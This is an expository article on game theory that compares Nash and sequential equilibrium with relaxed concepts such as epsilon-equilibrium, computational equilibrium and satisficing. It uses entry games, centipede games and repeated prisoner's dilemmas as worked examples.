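# Relaxed equilibrium concepts for sequential games, compared with Nash and sequential equilibrium

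## How Nash and sequential equilibrium solve a game played in turns

Game theory is the study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. In many of these situations, the participants choose in turn. For example, a firm enters a market and the firm already there responds, or one side makes an offer and the other accepts or walks away. Game theorists call the formal model of such a situation a sequential game, or a game in extensive form, and draw it as a tree that shows who moves when, what each player knows when they move, and what each player gets at each ending.

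An equilibrium concept picks out the ways of playing a game that players would stick to if everyone expected them. John Nash proposed the best-known one in 1950. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Sequential equilibrium, which Kreps and Wilson (1982) introduced in *Sequential Equilibria* for games played in turns, also requires that whenever a player has to move, her plan from there on is the best available given what she believes has happened so far, even at points the players never expect to reach. Both concepts make the strong assumptions that players choose exactly the best reply and are right about what the others do.

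Economists have since built weaker concepts in which players accept small losses, stop at an option that is good enough, choose better moves more often than worse ones but not always, judge a plan from a few tries, or treat different situations as if they were alike. The term "relaxed equilibrium" covers all of these concepts that keep the defining feature of an equilibrium, which is that each player responds, in the weakened sense, to what the others actually do. Nash and sequential equilibrium are the standard for comparison, and a few small games are enough to show how they work.

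### An entry game with an empty threat

Player 1 is a firm that can stay Out of a market or go In. If it stays Out, the game ends and the payoffs are (1,3), with player 1's payoff listed first. If it goes In, player 2, the firm already in the market, can either Fight, which gives (0,0), or Accommodate, which gives (2,2).

A strategy is a complete plan, with a choice for every point where the player might have to move, so player 2 has a strategy even if player 1 stays Out. In the pair (Out, Fight), player 1 gets 1 by staying out and would get 0 by entering, since player 2 plans to fight. Player 2 gets 3 whatever she plans, since player 1 stays out. Neither gains by changing alone, so (Out, Fight) is a Nash equilibrium. (In, Accommodate) is another. Out remains a best choice for player 1 as long as player 2 would fight with probability at least 1/2, because entering then gives player 1 at most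 1. The game therefore has infinitely many Nash equilibria but only two equilibrium outcomes. Kreps and Wilson proved that, for almost all payoffs that one can attach to a given tree, the Nash equilibria lead to finitely many outcomes.

(Out, Fight) relies on a threat that player 2 would not carry out. Once player 1 is in, player 2 would lose 2 by fighting, and she cannot commit to it beforehand. Reinhard Selten made this argument in 1965. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) repeats it for a game similar to the entry game, arguing that it is unreasonable for player 1 to expect player 2 to stick to the agreement.

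Selten proposed subgame-perfect equilibrium as a remedy. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single point and forms a game by itself. Strategies are subgame-perfect if they form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In the entry game, a subgame starts at player 2's move. Fight is not optimal there, so only (In, Accommodate) is subgame-perfect. Every finite game has at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium.

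### The same threat behind a veil

Now suppose player 1 can enter in two ways, small or large, and player 2 sees only that player 1 has entered. The two points where player 2 might be moving form one information set, a group of points that the mover cannot distinguish. Her strategy must prescribe the same behaviour at both.

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 accommodates |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stays out | (1,3) | (1,3) |
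| Player 1 enters small | (0,0) | (2,1) |
| Player 1 enters large | (0,0) | (3,1) |

(Out, Fight) is a Nash equilibrium here for the same reason as before, but now it is also subgame-perfect. A subgame cannot cut through an information set, so no subgame starts at player 2's move. The only subgame is the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame-perfect.

Player 2's threat to fight is still not credible. Suppose that after entry she assigns probability p to small entry and 1 − p to large entry. Fighting gives her a payoff of 0 and accommodating gives her p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1, so fighting is not optimal for any p. Given that she accommodates, player 1 enters large and gets 3. To turn this argument into a general rule, a solution concept has to specify what players believe at their information sets as well as what they do there.

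### Kreps and Wilson's definition

A behavioural strategy assigns a probability to each move available at each of a player's information sets. A system of beliefs gives the probability that the mover at each information set assigns to being at each point in it. Kreps and Wilson use the term "assessment" for a profile of behavioural strategies b together with a system of beliefs μ. An assessment (b, μ) is a sequential equilibrium if it satisfies two conditions, given here as Cao and Dang (2025) state them in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium*.

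1. Sequential rationality. Write U(b, μ | I) for the expected payoff, from information set I onward, of the player who moves at I. Then U(b, μ | I) ≥ U(b′, μ | I) at every I, reached or not, and for every b′ that differs from b only in that player's own strategy.
2. Consistency. Some sequence of assessments (b¹, μ¹), (b², μ²), … converges to (b, μ), where every bⁿ gives every move a positive probability and every μⁿ comes from bⁿ by Bayes' rule. For a point x in I this means μⁿ(x) = Pr(x | bⁿ) / Pr(I | bⁿ).

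When play reaches an information set with positive probability, Bayes' rule gives the belief there. When that probability is zero, the formula divides zero by zero. In a sequential equilibrium, the belief is then the limit of the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives when players make every possible mistake with some small probability, as the probabilities of those mistakes go to zero.

In the two-way entry game, consistency does not restrict player 2's belief when player 1 stays out, so sequential rationality alone rules out Fight. Suppose player 1 intends to stay out but slips into small entry with probability s/n and into large entry with probability t/n. Player 2's belief in small entry is then s/(s + t) for every n, which can be any number strictly between 0 and 1, depending on s and t. If the probability of one slip shrinks faster than that of the other, the belief tends to 0 or 1.

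Miltersen and Sørensen's game Guess-the-Ace shows why consistency matters. *Sequential irrationality and Nash equilibrium refinements* (Farina, 2021) uses it in teaching. A dealer shuffles a deck and leaves it face down. Player 1 can quit or offer player 2 $1000 for guessing correctly whether the top card is the ace of spades. In equilibrium player 1 quits, so player 2 never guesses and Nash equilibrium allows her to plan either guess. But if player 1 makes the offer by mistake, guessing "not the ace" is worth more than $980 on average and guessing "the ace" less than $20. Sequential rationality alone would still permit the bad guess, because player 2 could believe, at a point she never expected to reach, that the ace is certainly on top. Consistency forbids that belief because player 1 has not seen the card, so a mistaken offer is equally likely whatever the card is. Player 2's probability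 that the ace is on top is therefore 1/52 all along the sequence and in the limit.

In Bonanno's (2015) textbook, weak sequential equilibrium requires sequential rationality but applies Bayes' rule only at information sets reached in play. Such an equilibrium need not even be subgame perfect.

Several papers criticize the consistency condition. In *A characterization of sequential equilibrium in terms of AGM belief revision*, Bonanno writes that sequential rationality has a clear meaning, while consistency is "purely technical". He rebuilds consistency from a shared ranking of possible histories by plausibility. A surprised player adopts the most plausible histories that fit what she has seen. Cao and Dang add that the definition gives no guidance on how to construct the sequence, and that Kreps and Wilson wondered what the right definition was. Kreps and Wilson had also claimed that one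 can always derive consistent beliefs by Bayes' rule from some alternative strategy profile, a claim that Kreps and Ramey (1987) corrected in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*.

Every finite game with perfect recall, meaning that no player forgets what she once knew or did, has a sequential equilibrium. Kreps and Wilson derived this from an earlier theorem in Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975). The proof first requires every move at every information set to have at least some tiny probability. The constrained game has a Nash equilibrium by the usual fixed-point argument. Strategies and beliefs are lists of probabilities, so some subsequence of them converges as the minimum probability shrinks to zero, and the limit is consistent by construction. Payoffs vary continuously, so a move that is worse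 than another in the limit was already worse just before it. That move therefore had only the minimum probability, and its probability in the limit is zero.

Finiteness matters here because a player with a continuum of moves cannot give each one a positive probability. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026) extend sequential equilibrium to some such games in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*. They start from a result by Myerson and Reny for finite games with perfect recall in which every chance event has positive probability. In these games, the strategies of sequential equilibria are exactly the limits, as ε goes to zero, of relaxed solutions in which players give every move positive probability and come within ε of the optimum at every information set.

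### Two centipede games, solved backwards

When every information set contains a single point, the player to move always knows their position in the tree, and one can find the sequential equilibria by working backward from the end. The centipede game is the standard exercise for this method.

In the short version, player 1 can stop, with payoffs (1,0), or continue. Player 2 can then stop, for (0,3), or continue, for (2,2). Player 2 prefers 3 to 2 and stops. Player 1 foresees this and stops at once to get 1 instead of 0, although both players would be better off at (2,2).

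The long version has four moves. Player 1 makes moves 1 and 3, and player 2 makes moves 2 and 4. At each move, the player can take the larger part of a pile of money, which ends the game, or pass, which doubles the pile.

| Ending | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes at move 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Player 2 takes at move 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Player 1 takes at move 3 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
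| Player 2 takes at move 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Nobody takes | 6.40 | 1.60 |

At move 4, player 2 takes because 3.20 is more than 1.60. Player 1 therefore takes at move 3, getting 1.60 instead of 0.80. By the same reasoning, player 2 takes at move 2 to get 0.80 instead of 0.40, and player 1 takes at move 1 to get 0.40 instead of 0.20. The unique sequential equilibrium is to take at every move, so the game ends at move 1 and the players receive a total of 0.50 out of a possible 8.00.

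Nash equilibrium gives the same outcome here and allows more strategies. Player 1 takes at move 1 in every Nash equilibrium, but player 2 only needs to plan to take at move 2 with high enough probability. If she takes there with probability q, player 1's expected payoff from passing once and taking at move 3 is 0.20q + 1.60(1 − q). This is no better than the 0.40 from taking at move 1 only if q is at least 6/7.

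The long game also shows two other ways of writing down a sequential game, and some relaxed concepts depend on the choice between them. Player 1 has two moves with two options each, which makes four complete plans. Two of these, "take, then take" and "take, then pass", are the same in practice, because taking at move 1 means that move 3 never comes. The reduced strategic form merges such duplicates and sets out the game as a table of the plans that remain:

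| | Player 2 takes at 2 | Player 2 takes at 4 | Player 2 never takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes at 1 | (0.40,0.10) | (0.40,0.10) | (0.40,0.10) |
| Player 1 takes at 3 | (0.20,0.80) | (1.60,0.40) | (1.60,0.40) |
| Player 1 never takes | (0.20,0.80) | (0.80,3.20) | (6.40,1.60) |

The agent form instead assigns a separate agent to each of a player's information sets, so the long centipede becomes a game among four agents. Each agent receives the payoff of the player she acts for. Selten introduced this form because the table of whole plans does not show which equilibria are subgame-perfect.

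The two forms can disagree about what counts as a Nash equilibrium, although van Damme treats them as interchangeable for this purpose. Suppose player 1 takes at move 1 and would pass at move 3, while player 2 would take with probability 0.7 at move 2 and for certain at move 4. The agent at move 1 gets 0.40 by taking and 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.38 by passing, so she has no reason to switch. The other agents never move, so this is a Nash equilibrium in the agent form. But a player 1 who controls both moves can get 0.62 by passing at move 1 and taking at move 3. Sequential equilibrium removes the disagreement because it requires the agent at move 3 to take as well. Cao and Dang prove more generally that when beliefs are consistent, it is enough to check each information set on its own, with the player's other choices fixed.

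### Doubts about reasoning backwards

The argument for taking at move 3 assumes that player 2 will behave rationally at move 4. But play reaches move 3 only if player 2 has passed at move 2, which by the same argument she would never do if she were rational. Van Damme surveys the long debate over whether player 1 should still trust her rationality at that point. Philip Reny argued that the assumption of common knowledge of rationality undermines itself once someone has visibly violated it. Robert Aumann held that in games like this one the assumption is coherent and implies backward induction.

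Selten himself raised the best-known concern in 1978, with the chain-store paradox. One incumbent faces a different potential entrant in each of finitely many towns, in a game much like the entry game. In the last town she has no reputation left to protect, so she accommodates. The entrant in the second-to-last town can work this out and so has nothing to fear either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first town. Yet even people who accept this logic expect the incumbent to fight early entrants to deter later ones. Selten concluded that a theory of perfect rationality may have limited relevance to what people do.

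Other theorists thought the model was at fault. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, among others, gave the incumbent a tiny chance of really preferring to fight, which makes deterrence rational. *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) found that subjects often passed, and tried to explain this by similarly adding a small chance that the opponent is an altruist. Relaxed equilibria mostly keep the original game but describe the players differently.

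### The assumptions that a relaxed concept can drop

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 to replace "the global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms really have, and he later coined the term bounded rationality for this programme. *Rationality, bounded* (Simon, 2008) describes the limits on decision makers as limits of knowledge and computational capacity. Much of the work in this tradition studies how people make decisions, while relaxed equilibrium concepts apply these limits to players but still describe an equilibrium.

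Nash and sequential equilibrium combine several assumptions, and one can be dropped while the others are kept. The easiest to see is exact optimization, which gives probability zero to any move that falls short of the best, however slightly. In the long centipede, if the opponent will take at the next move, passing at move 1 lowers player 1's payoff by only 0.20, while passing at move 4 lowers player 2's by 1.60, yet the definitions treat the two mistakes alike.

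A player can optimize perfectly and still be wrong about how the others will play. If player 1 thinks that player 2 will pass at move 2 with probability above 1/7, then passing at move 1 is optimal given that belief. In the short centipede the threshold is 1/2. Some mistaken beliefs would survive any amount of experience. Suppose that in the entry game player 2 would accommodate, but player 1 believes that she would fight and stays out. He never sees her move, so he never learns that he is wrong. These strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, but they are a self-confirming equilibrium, a weaker concept of Fudenberg and Levine's that requires beliefs to be right only about moves at information sets that play reaches.

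Sequential equilibrium adds sensible beliefs at unreached points to Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium concept can do without them, but (Out, Fight) is then an equilibrium of the two-way entry game again. Alternatively, a concept can have players choose every move with positive probability. Play can then reach every point, so Bayes' rule determines all beliefs, with no need to take limits.

The last assumption behind every calculation above is that the players know all the moves and payoffs and can work through them from the end. Van Damme gives the example of chess, where backward induction is well defined but may be impossible to follow because nobody can compute the solution. The four-move centipede is easy to solve backward on paper, but a person playing it for the first time may not have done so, and a player who knows only how a plan turned out on a few earlier occasions may not be able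 to.

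## Epsilon-equilibrium: tolerating small losses

The simplest way to weaken the best reply is to let players pass up small gains. A set of strategies is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium if no player could raise her expected payoff by more than a fixed amount ε by changing her own strategy alone. Write u_i(s) for player i's expected payoff when everyone follows the strategies s, and u_i(s_i′, s_−i) for her payoff when she switches to s_i′ and the others do not. The condition is

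u_i(s) ≥ u_i(s_i′, s_−i) − ε

for every player i and every alternative s_i′. The tolerance ε has the same units as the payoffs, and setting it to zero gives back Nash equilibrium. Players may stop short of the best reply because the last bit of profit does not repay the trouble of finding it.

### Cooperation in long but finite games

Roy Radner applied the idea to games played over time in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980). In his model, a fixed number of firms make the same product for a finite number of periods. Each firm chooses its output every period, and the price depends on total output. The firms would earn most by jointly holding output down, but then each could profit by producing more. If firms play exact best replies, the cartel unravels from the last period backward, like the incumbent's reputation in the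 chain-store paradox. Radner showed that if firms are satisfied to get close to their best reply, and the industry lasts long relative to the number of firms, there are equilibria in which the cartel holds for any given length of time. When there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime, every equilibrium is close to the competitive one.

The mechanism is easier to see in the prisoner's dilemma. *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) explains it there, drawing on a later article by Radner. Two players each cooperate or defect. Both get 10 if both cooperate and y if both defect. If only one defects, he gets x and the other gets 0, with x > 10 > y > 0. They play T times and care about their average payoff. Let C_k be the plan of cooperating through period k, or until the other player defects, and defecting after that.

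The best reply to C_k is C_{k−1}, which defects one period earlier, and this is why cooperation unravels. The patient plan C_{T−1} instead cooperates until the last period unless the other player defects first. Compared with the best reply, it yields 10 instead of x in period k, and 0 instead of y in period k + 1, when the opponent defects and the patient player does not. All other payoffs are the same, so the loss is at most x + y − 10 in total, or (x + y − 10)/T on average, whatever k is. With x = 14 and y = 4, the average loss is 0.8 over ten periods and 0.08 over a hundred, while mutual cooperation yields 10 per period. If both players use the same C_k, each falls short of the best reply by only (x − 10)/T on average. With a tolerance of that size, cooperation of any duration is therefore an equilibrium, which is a simple version of Radner's first result.

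Adding firms has the opposite effect. Suppose N firms in a cartel have no costs and the price is 1 minus the average output per firm, so that the market grows with the number of sellers. The cartel does best when each firm produces 1/2 and earns 1/4 per period. A firm that cheats for one period gains (N − 1)²/(16N), which is 0.03 with two firms and more than 6 with a hundred. Cheating once late in the cartel's life therefore adds about N/(16T) to a firm's average profit when N is large, and this gain stays within a fixed tolerance only if T is large compared with N.

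### At which point the loss counts

The definition compares whole strategies from the start of the game, so it weights the loss from a mistake by the probability that the player gets to make it. In the entry game, (Out, Fight) satisfies the definition with ε = 0 because player 2 never has to fight. If player 1 enters with probability 0.01, the plan to fight lowers player 2's expected payoff by 0.02, although fighting an actual entrant lowers it by 2.

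Radner therefore also required players to come within ε of the best payoff after every history (every possible sequence of earlier moves). Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, distinguish two ways to value the loss at that point. In an ex ante perfect ε-equilibrium, their name for Radner's concept, the player discounts the loss back to the start of the game. In a contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium, she values it at the time of the move. The two concepts coincide without discounting. The entry game has no discounting, so (Out, Fight) fails both unless ε is at least 2. In the entry game where player 2 cannot tell small entry from large, the same test at her information set requires ε to be at least 1, whatever she believes.

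With discounting, the difference between the ex ante and contemporaneous tests can be large. Mailath and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma that pays 2 each for cooperation, 0 each for defection, and 3 and −1 when only one player defects. The players play it in periods 0 to N with discount factor δ, and both cooperate until someone defects. If δ is close to 1, the only profitable deviation is to defect in period N. This gains 1 in that period, which is worth only δ^N in period 0. With δ = 0.99 and N = 500, δ^N is about 0.007, so cooperation in every period passes the ex ante test with a tolerance of 0.01. Under the contemporaneous test, the only equilibrium for any ε below 1 is to defect in every period.

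The four-move centipede has no discounting, so the contemporaneous test only requires reading losses from the payoff table. Suppose players do not randomize and that whoever moves after the last pass would take.

| Play reaches | Who makes the costly pass | Payoff from passing | Payoff from taking | Tolerance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 2 | Player 1 at move 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Move 3 | Player 2 at move 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
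| Move 4 | Player 1 at move 3 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| The end, nobody taking | Player 2 at move 4 | 1.60 | 3.20 | 1.60 |

Measured at the move itself, only the last pass lowers the passer's payoff, because earlier passes lead to a larger pile for the player who makes them. With ε below 0.20, taking at every move is the only equilibrium in this table. Mailath and colleagues prove more generally that in any finite game, once ε is small enough, the equilibria without randomization are exactly the subgame-perfect ones, under either test. Radner could get cooperation with arbitrarily small ε only because he let the number of periods grow as ε fell.

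Randomization changes these thresholds because the definition limits only a player's expected loss, so a player can make a large mistake with small probability. Suppose player 2 passes at move 4 with probability 1/8. This lowers her expected payoff by 1/8 × 1.60 = 0.20. Player 1 now expects 7/8 × 0.80 + 1/8 × 6.40 = 1.50 from passing at move 3, only 0.10 less than he gets by taking. So with a tolerance of 0.20, play can reach move 4 for certain, whereas without randomization it gets only as far as move 2. A stricter definition requires every move that a player deliberately uses to come within ε of the best one. Under that definition, player 2 cannot choose to pass at move 4, even with small probability, unless ε is at least 1.60, and the thresholds in the table hold again.

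Mailath and colleagues used the concept for a different purpose. Economists can rarely be sure of the payoffs in the games they write down, and Mailath and colleagues wanted to avoid overlooking any equilibrium of the true game. They prove that, for a suitably small ε, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of a game with nearly the same payoffs is a contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium of the game as written. Conversely, every such ε-equilibrium without randomization is subgame-perfect in some nearby game. In the centipede, suppose player 1 really gets 0.30 both when he takes at move 1 and when player 2 takes at move 2, instead of the 0.40 and 0.20 in the game as written. Passing at move 1 is then an exact best reply. Under this interpretation, ε reflects the economist's uncertainty about the payoffs, and the players may be perfectly rational.

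### Binmore's objection

In *Just Playing* (1998), Ken Binmore raised two objections to using ε-equilibrium to explain cooperation, which Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019) repeat in *Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics and Cooperation in the Centipede Game*. First, whether there are any ε-equilibria beyond the Nash equilibria depends on how large ε is relative to the stakes. Second, the backward induction solution always remains an ε-equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is one.

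In the centipede game, a tolerance of 0.40 is enough for play to reach move 3, but if all the payoffs are multiplied by ten, players with the same tolerance must take at once. With a tolerance of 0.80, the game can end at any of the four moves, and the definition gives no basis for choosing among them. Top-k choice doesn't depend on payoff units because it counts how many replies are better, not how much better they are. Quantal response makes large mistakes rarer than small ones.

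*Cooperation for pennies* (Conlon 1996) shows that in finitely repeated smooth games, a very small ε supports full cooperation until very near the end, and the size of ε has very little effect on behaviour. Smoothness plausibly matters because a small departure from a best reply lowers a player's own payoff in proportion to the square of the departure, while it can raise the other player's payoff in proportion to its size. The centipede game offers only two moves at a time, so a player cannot depart slightly from the best reply.

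Always defecting is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it is a poor choice for someone unsure of the opponent. Friedman and Oprea call waiting longer to defect "nearly dominant". With x = 14, y = 4 and 60 rounds, defecting from the start earns 5.8 less per round than the best reply to an opponent who plans to cooperate through round 59. The patient plan, which cooperates until late in the game unless the opponent defects first, never loses more than 0.13 per round, whatever the opponent's cutoff.

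Friedman and Oprea also tested whether the amount at stake in each move matters. Pairs of students played 60-second prisoner's dilemmas, switching partners after each one, more than thirty times in a session. Some could change their action at any moment, some only at the end of each of eight subperiods, and some chose once. The total at stake was the same in all three conditions. After the first twelve rounds, players cooperated with each other nearly 80 percent of the time in continuous play, about 30 percent with eight subperiods, and never in the one-shot game. In later sessions with two to 60 subperiods, cooperation rose almost in a straight line as the subperiods got shorter. A fixed tolerance for losses predicts this rise, since each subperiod is worth less when there are more of them. Theories of play in continuous time also predict full cooperation in the limit, so the high rate in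 continuous play does not distinguish ε-equilibrium from them. The gradual rise is better evidence for ε-equilibrium, and Friedman and Oprea had used the concept to predict it before they ran the later sessions.

### Approximate best replies in exact theory

Small tolerances also appear in the theory of fully rational players. Kreps and Wilson proved that a set of strategies is a sequential equilibrium exactly when it is the limit of Nash equilibria of versions of the game with slightly different payoffs and small chances of mistakes. In *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*, Dilmé (2025) points out that this makes the concept plausible because small payoff differences and occasional mistakes are likely in practice, and an outside observer may not notice them.

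A tolerance that shrinks to zero can replace the changed payoffs, as in the result that Greinecker and colleagues start from. In the entry game, if a sequence of strategies converges to (Out, Fight) and gives every move positive probability, player 2 fights with probability approaching 1 when player 1 enters by mistake. She then loses almost 2 each time, which eventually exceeds any tolerance that goes to zero.

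Setting the tolerance to zero at every step of the sequence gives Selten's perfect equilibrium, which is slightly stricter than sequential equilibrium. If player 1 gets 2 instead of 1 by staying out of the entry game, (In, Accommodate) is a sequential equilibrium, since player 1 gets 2 either way. But if player 2 fights by mistake with probability 1/n, entering yields only 2 − 2/n, so staying out is strictly better. A tolerance of 2/n allows this loss and goes to zero as n grows.

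Sequential equilibrium requires only that some pattern of mistakes support the outcome. *Sequentially Stable Outcomes* (Dilmé, 2024) defines a stricter condition, under which an outcome is sequentially stable if, for every pattern of mistakes whose probabilities shrink to zero, there are approximate equilibria whose tolerances also shrink to zero and whose outcomes converge to that outcome.

The beer–quiche game of In-Koo Cho and David Kreps shows the difference. Player 1 is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only he knows which. He has beer or quiche for breakfast, and player 2 sees his choice and decides whether to fight him. Player 1 gets 1 for having the breakfast he prefers (beer if he is strong, quiche if he is weak) and another 2 if player 2 does not fight him. Player 2 gets 1 for fighting a weak player 1 or not fighting a strong one, and 0 otherwise.

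In one sequential equilibrium both types have quiche, because player 2 would fight anyone who had beer. She would do so only if she thought a beer drinker was probably weak, as she will if the weak type has beer by mistake much more often than the strong type. If instead the strong type has beer by mistake with probability 1/n and the weak type with probability 1/n², player 2 takes a beer drinker to be strong and doesn't fight him, so the strong type prefers beer. Player 2 would still think a beer drinker was probably weak only if the weak type also chose beer on purpose. He would have to tolerate a loss of about 1 to do that, since he gets about 3 from quiche and at most 2 from beer. The quiche outcome is therefore not sequentially stable.

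In the 2023 version of the paper, Dilmé shows that the outcome in which both types have beer survives every pattern of mistakes. If a quiche eater is probably weak, player 2 fights him, and neither type wants quiche. If the strong type's slips make a quiche eater look strong, the weak type deliberately has quiche with a tiny probability, nine times that of the strong type's slip. A quiche eater is then equally likely to be weak or strong, so player 2 can fight half the time, which leaves the weak type indifferent between the two breakfasts.

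Dilmé proves that every finite game has a sequentially stable outcome, and that each such outcome comes from a sequential equilibrium. Existence depends on tolerating small losses. If players had to make exact best replies under every pattern of mistakes, many games would have no single solution. The best-known alternative, Kohlberg and Mertens's stable sets, selects a set of equilibria that is usually hard to find. However, sequential stability doesn't narrow down the Nash outcomes of games where everyone moves at once, since all of them are sequentially stable. Like sequential equilibrium, it can also depend on whether the tree shows two consecutive choices by one player as one move or two. The entry games and centipedes each have only one sequential equilibrium outcome, so that outcome must be the stable one.

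The form of the mistakes also matters. In Dilmé's 2025 paper, a player has a small probability of being an irrational type who follows a fixed plan throughout, rather than slipping at single moves. Consider a game in which player 1 can stop, for (2,2), or continue. Player 2 can then stop, for (1,1), or continue, and finally player 1 chooses between (0,0) and (3,3). Working backward gives (3,3). But suppose the most common irrational type continues at first and then chooses (0,0). If the rational player 1 stops at once, player 2 moves only when she faces an irrational type, so she is right to stop, which makes stopping at once right for the rational player 1. This makes precise Reny's doubt about trusting a player's rationality after a surprising move. Dilmé proves that the resulting equilibrium concept predicts the same outcomes as a weakened sequential equilibrium that Reny proposed in 1992.

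Approximate optimality can define a solution even where no exact one exists. *Sequential Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games with Infinite Sets of Types and Actions* (Myerson and Reny, 2015) gives an example in which player 1 picks a number between −1 and 1 while player 2 picks left or right. Players 3 and 4 see both choices, and each prefers left if the number is negative and right if it is positive. Player 1 wants players 3 and 4 to agree with each other, player 2's choice to differ from player 3's, and the number to be close to zero. He does almost as well as possible by randomizing between a tiny negative number and a tiny positive one. Moving closer to zero would be better for him, but at zero players 3 and 4 lose the signal that coordinates them. The game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, but its approximate equilibria converge to an obvious solution. Myerson and Reny use such limits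 to define their version of sequential equilibrium for infinite games.

### Players with limited computing power

The tolerance has another meaning when players cannot carry out every calculation. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) starts from a game in which player 1 secretly picks one of two options and seals her choice in an envelope. Player 2 then picks one of the same options, and player 1 opens the envelope or destroys it. Player 1 wins if she opens it and the choices differ. Otherwise player 2 wins.

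Two people can play this game without an envelope by using a commitment scheme from cryptography. Player 1 sends a string of symbols that encodes her choice, and later sends a key that reveals it. The string can be decoded in only one way, so she cannot change her choice after sending it. Nobody can feasibly work out the choice from the string alone, but a player with unlimited computing power could, so the tree of this new game gives player 2 full information. If player 2 replied exactly optimally, she would decode the string and win every time.

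When player 2 is limited to feasible strategies, there may be no best one. For any program that tries to break the code, another may do slightly better by running slightly longer. Halpern and colleagues therefore ignore negligible gains. They study a sequence of games with increasingly long strings, and call a strategy feasible if a program can carry it out in a time that grows no faster than some power of the string length n. A gain is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/n^c for every power c, as 1/2ⁿ does and 1/n² does not. In a computational Nash equilibrium, no player has a feasible deviation that gains more than a negligible amount. That amount may differ from one deviation to another, whereas an ε-Nash equilibrium uses a single ε for all deviations.

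Sequential equilibrium also needs a substitute for information sets. The strings for the two options differ, so the game tree puts them in different information sets, even though a feasible program cannot tell which option either string stands for. Halpern and colleagues therefore group two histories together if no feasible program can distinguish what the player sees in each, except with negligible probability. This grouping depends on how the other players play. For example, if player 1 picks her key from a short list that player 2 can search, player 2 can decode the string.

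Computational sequential equilibrium follows the tolerance form of Kreps and Wilson's characterization. The strategies must be the limit of a sequence of strategies that give every move positive probability. At each step of the sequence, no feasible change of plan at any group of histories may gain more than a negligible amount plus a tolerance that goes to zero. The gain is averaged over the whole group because, for any particular string, some program announces the right answer by luck, even though it does no better than guessing over all the strings.

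Halpern and colleagues prove that, under conditions ensuring that the sequence of games faithfully represents the envelope game, every Nash equilibrium of the envelope game corresponds to a computational Nash equilibrium of the sequence. The same holds for sequential equilibrium if the envelope game has perfect recall. One can therefore analyse the strategy in the envelope game and check the cryptography separately.

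The converse fails because the copy gives players more ways to coordinate. Suppose both players get 1 if their choices match, 0 if they do not, and −1 if player 1 fails to open the envelope. In the original game, they can match for certain only by settling on one option in advance. In the copy, player 1 can choose at random and encode the choice with a key that player 2 already knows, so player 2 can decode it and match every time. No pair of strategies in the original game produces choices that are random and always match.

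Halpern and colleagues use the theorem to let players randomize jointly among several Nash equilibria of a game without a trusted referee. Player 1 commits to a number, player 2 announces another, and the sum determines which equilibrium they play. An earlier protocol by Dodis, Halevi and Rabin punished a player who broke off by minimizing her payoff, even if this lowered the punisher's own payoff, which is the same kind of empty threat as Fight in the entry game. In the new protocol, if player 1 refuses to reveal her number, everyone plays the Nash equilibrium that is worst for her. This punishment is credible because each player is replying optimally to the others.

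## Satisficing: choosing any option that is good enough

Herbert Simon made the word "satisfice" out of "satisfy" and "suffice". A person who satisfices takes an option that meets some standard, though it is, in Simon's words, "not guaranteed to be either unique or in any sense the best".

Theorists have defined "good enough" in three ways. An option's payoff may be close to that of the best option, as in ε-equilibrium; its payoff may be at least a target amount, called the player's aspiration level; or the option may rank among the player's top k, for some fixed k.

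Player 2's last move in the four-move centipede shows how these rules differ. She gets 3.20 by taking and 1.60 by passing, so a tolerance of 1.60, an aspiration level of 1.50 or k = 2 would each let her pass. If all payoffs are ten times as large, passing gives her 16 less than taking, far more than the tolerance, but her payoff of 16 easily meets the aspiration level and passing still ranks second. If every payoff is instead 2.00 lower, passing still gives her 1.60 less than taking and still ranks second, but its payoff of −0.40 is below the aspiration level.

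### Equilibrium among the top k replies

Pradelski and Tarbush (2026), in *Satisficing Equilibrium*, build an equilibrium concept on ranks. Each player i has a whole number k_i. In a profile of actions a, one for each player, the rank of player i's action is

rank_i(a) = 1 + the number of her other actions that she strictly prefers, given what the others do.

The profile is a satisficing equilibrium if rank_i(a) ≤ k_i for every player. If every k_i is 1, the profile is a pure Nash equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium without randomization). If every k_i is 2, every player chooses a best or second-best reply. Raising k_i can add equilibria but never removes one.

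The definition uses only the order of a player's preferences, and players do not randomize. Limited search is one reason to use ranks. A player who has time to examine only m − k + 1 of her m options, and takes the best of those, ends up with one of her top k because she has missed only k − 1 options. She need not know the rank of her choice and may even believe it is the best of all m. Salvador Barberà and colleagues showed in 2022 that choice data alone cannot distinguish a broad class of such theories from top-k choice.

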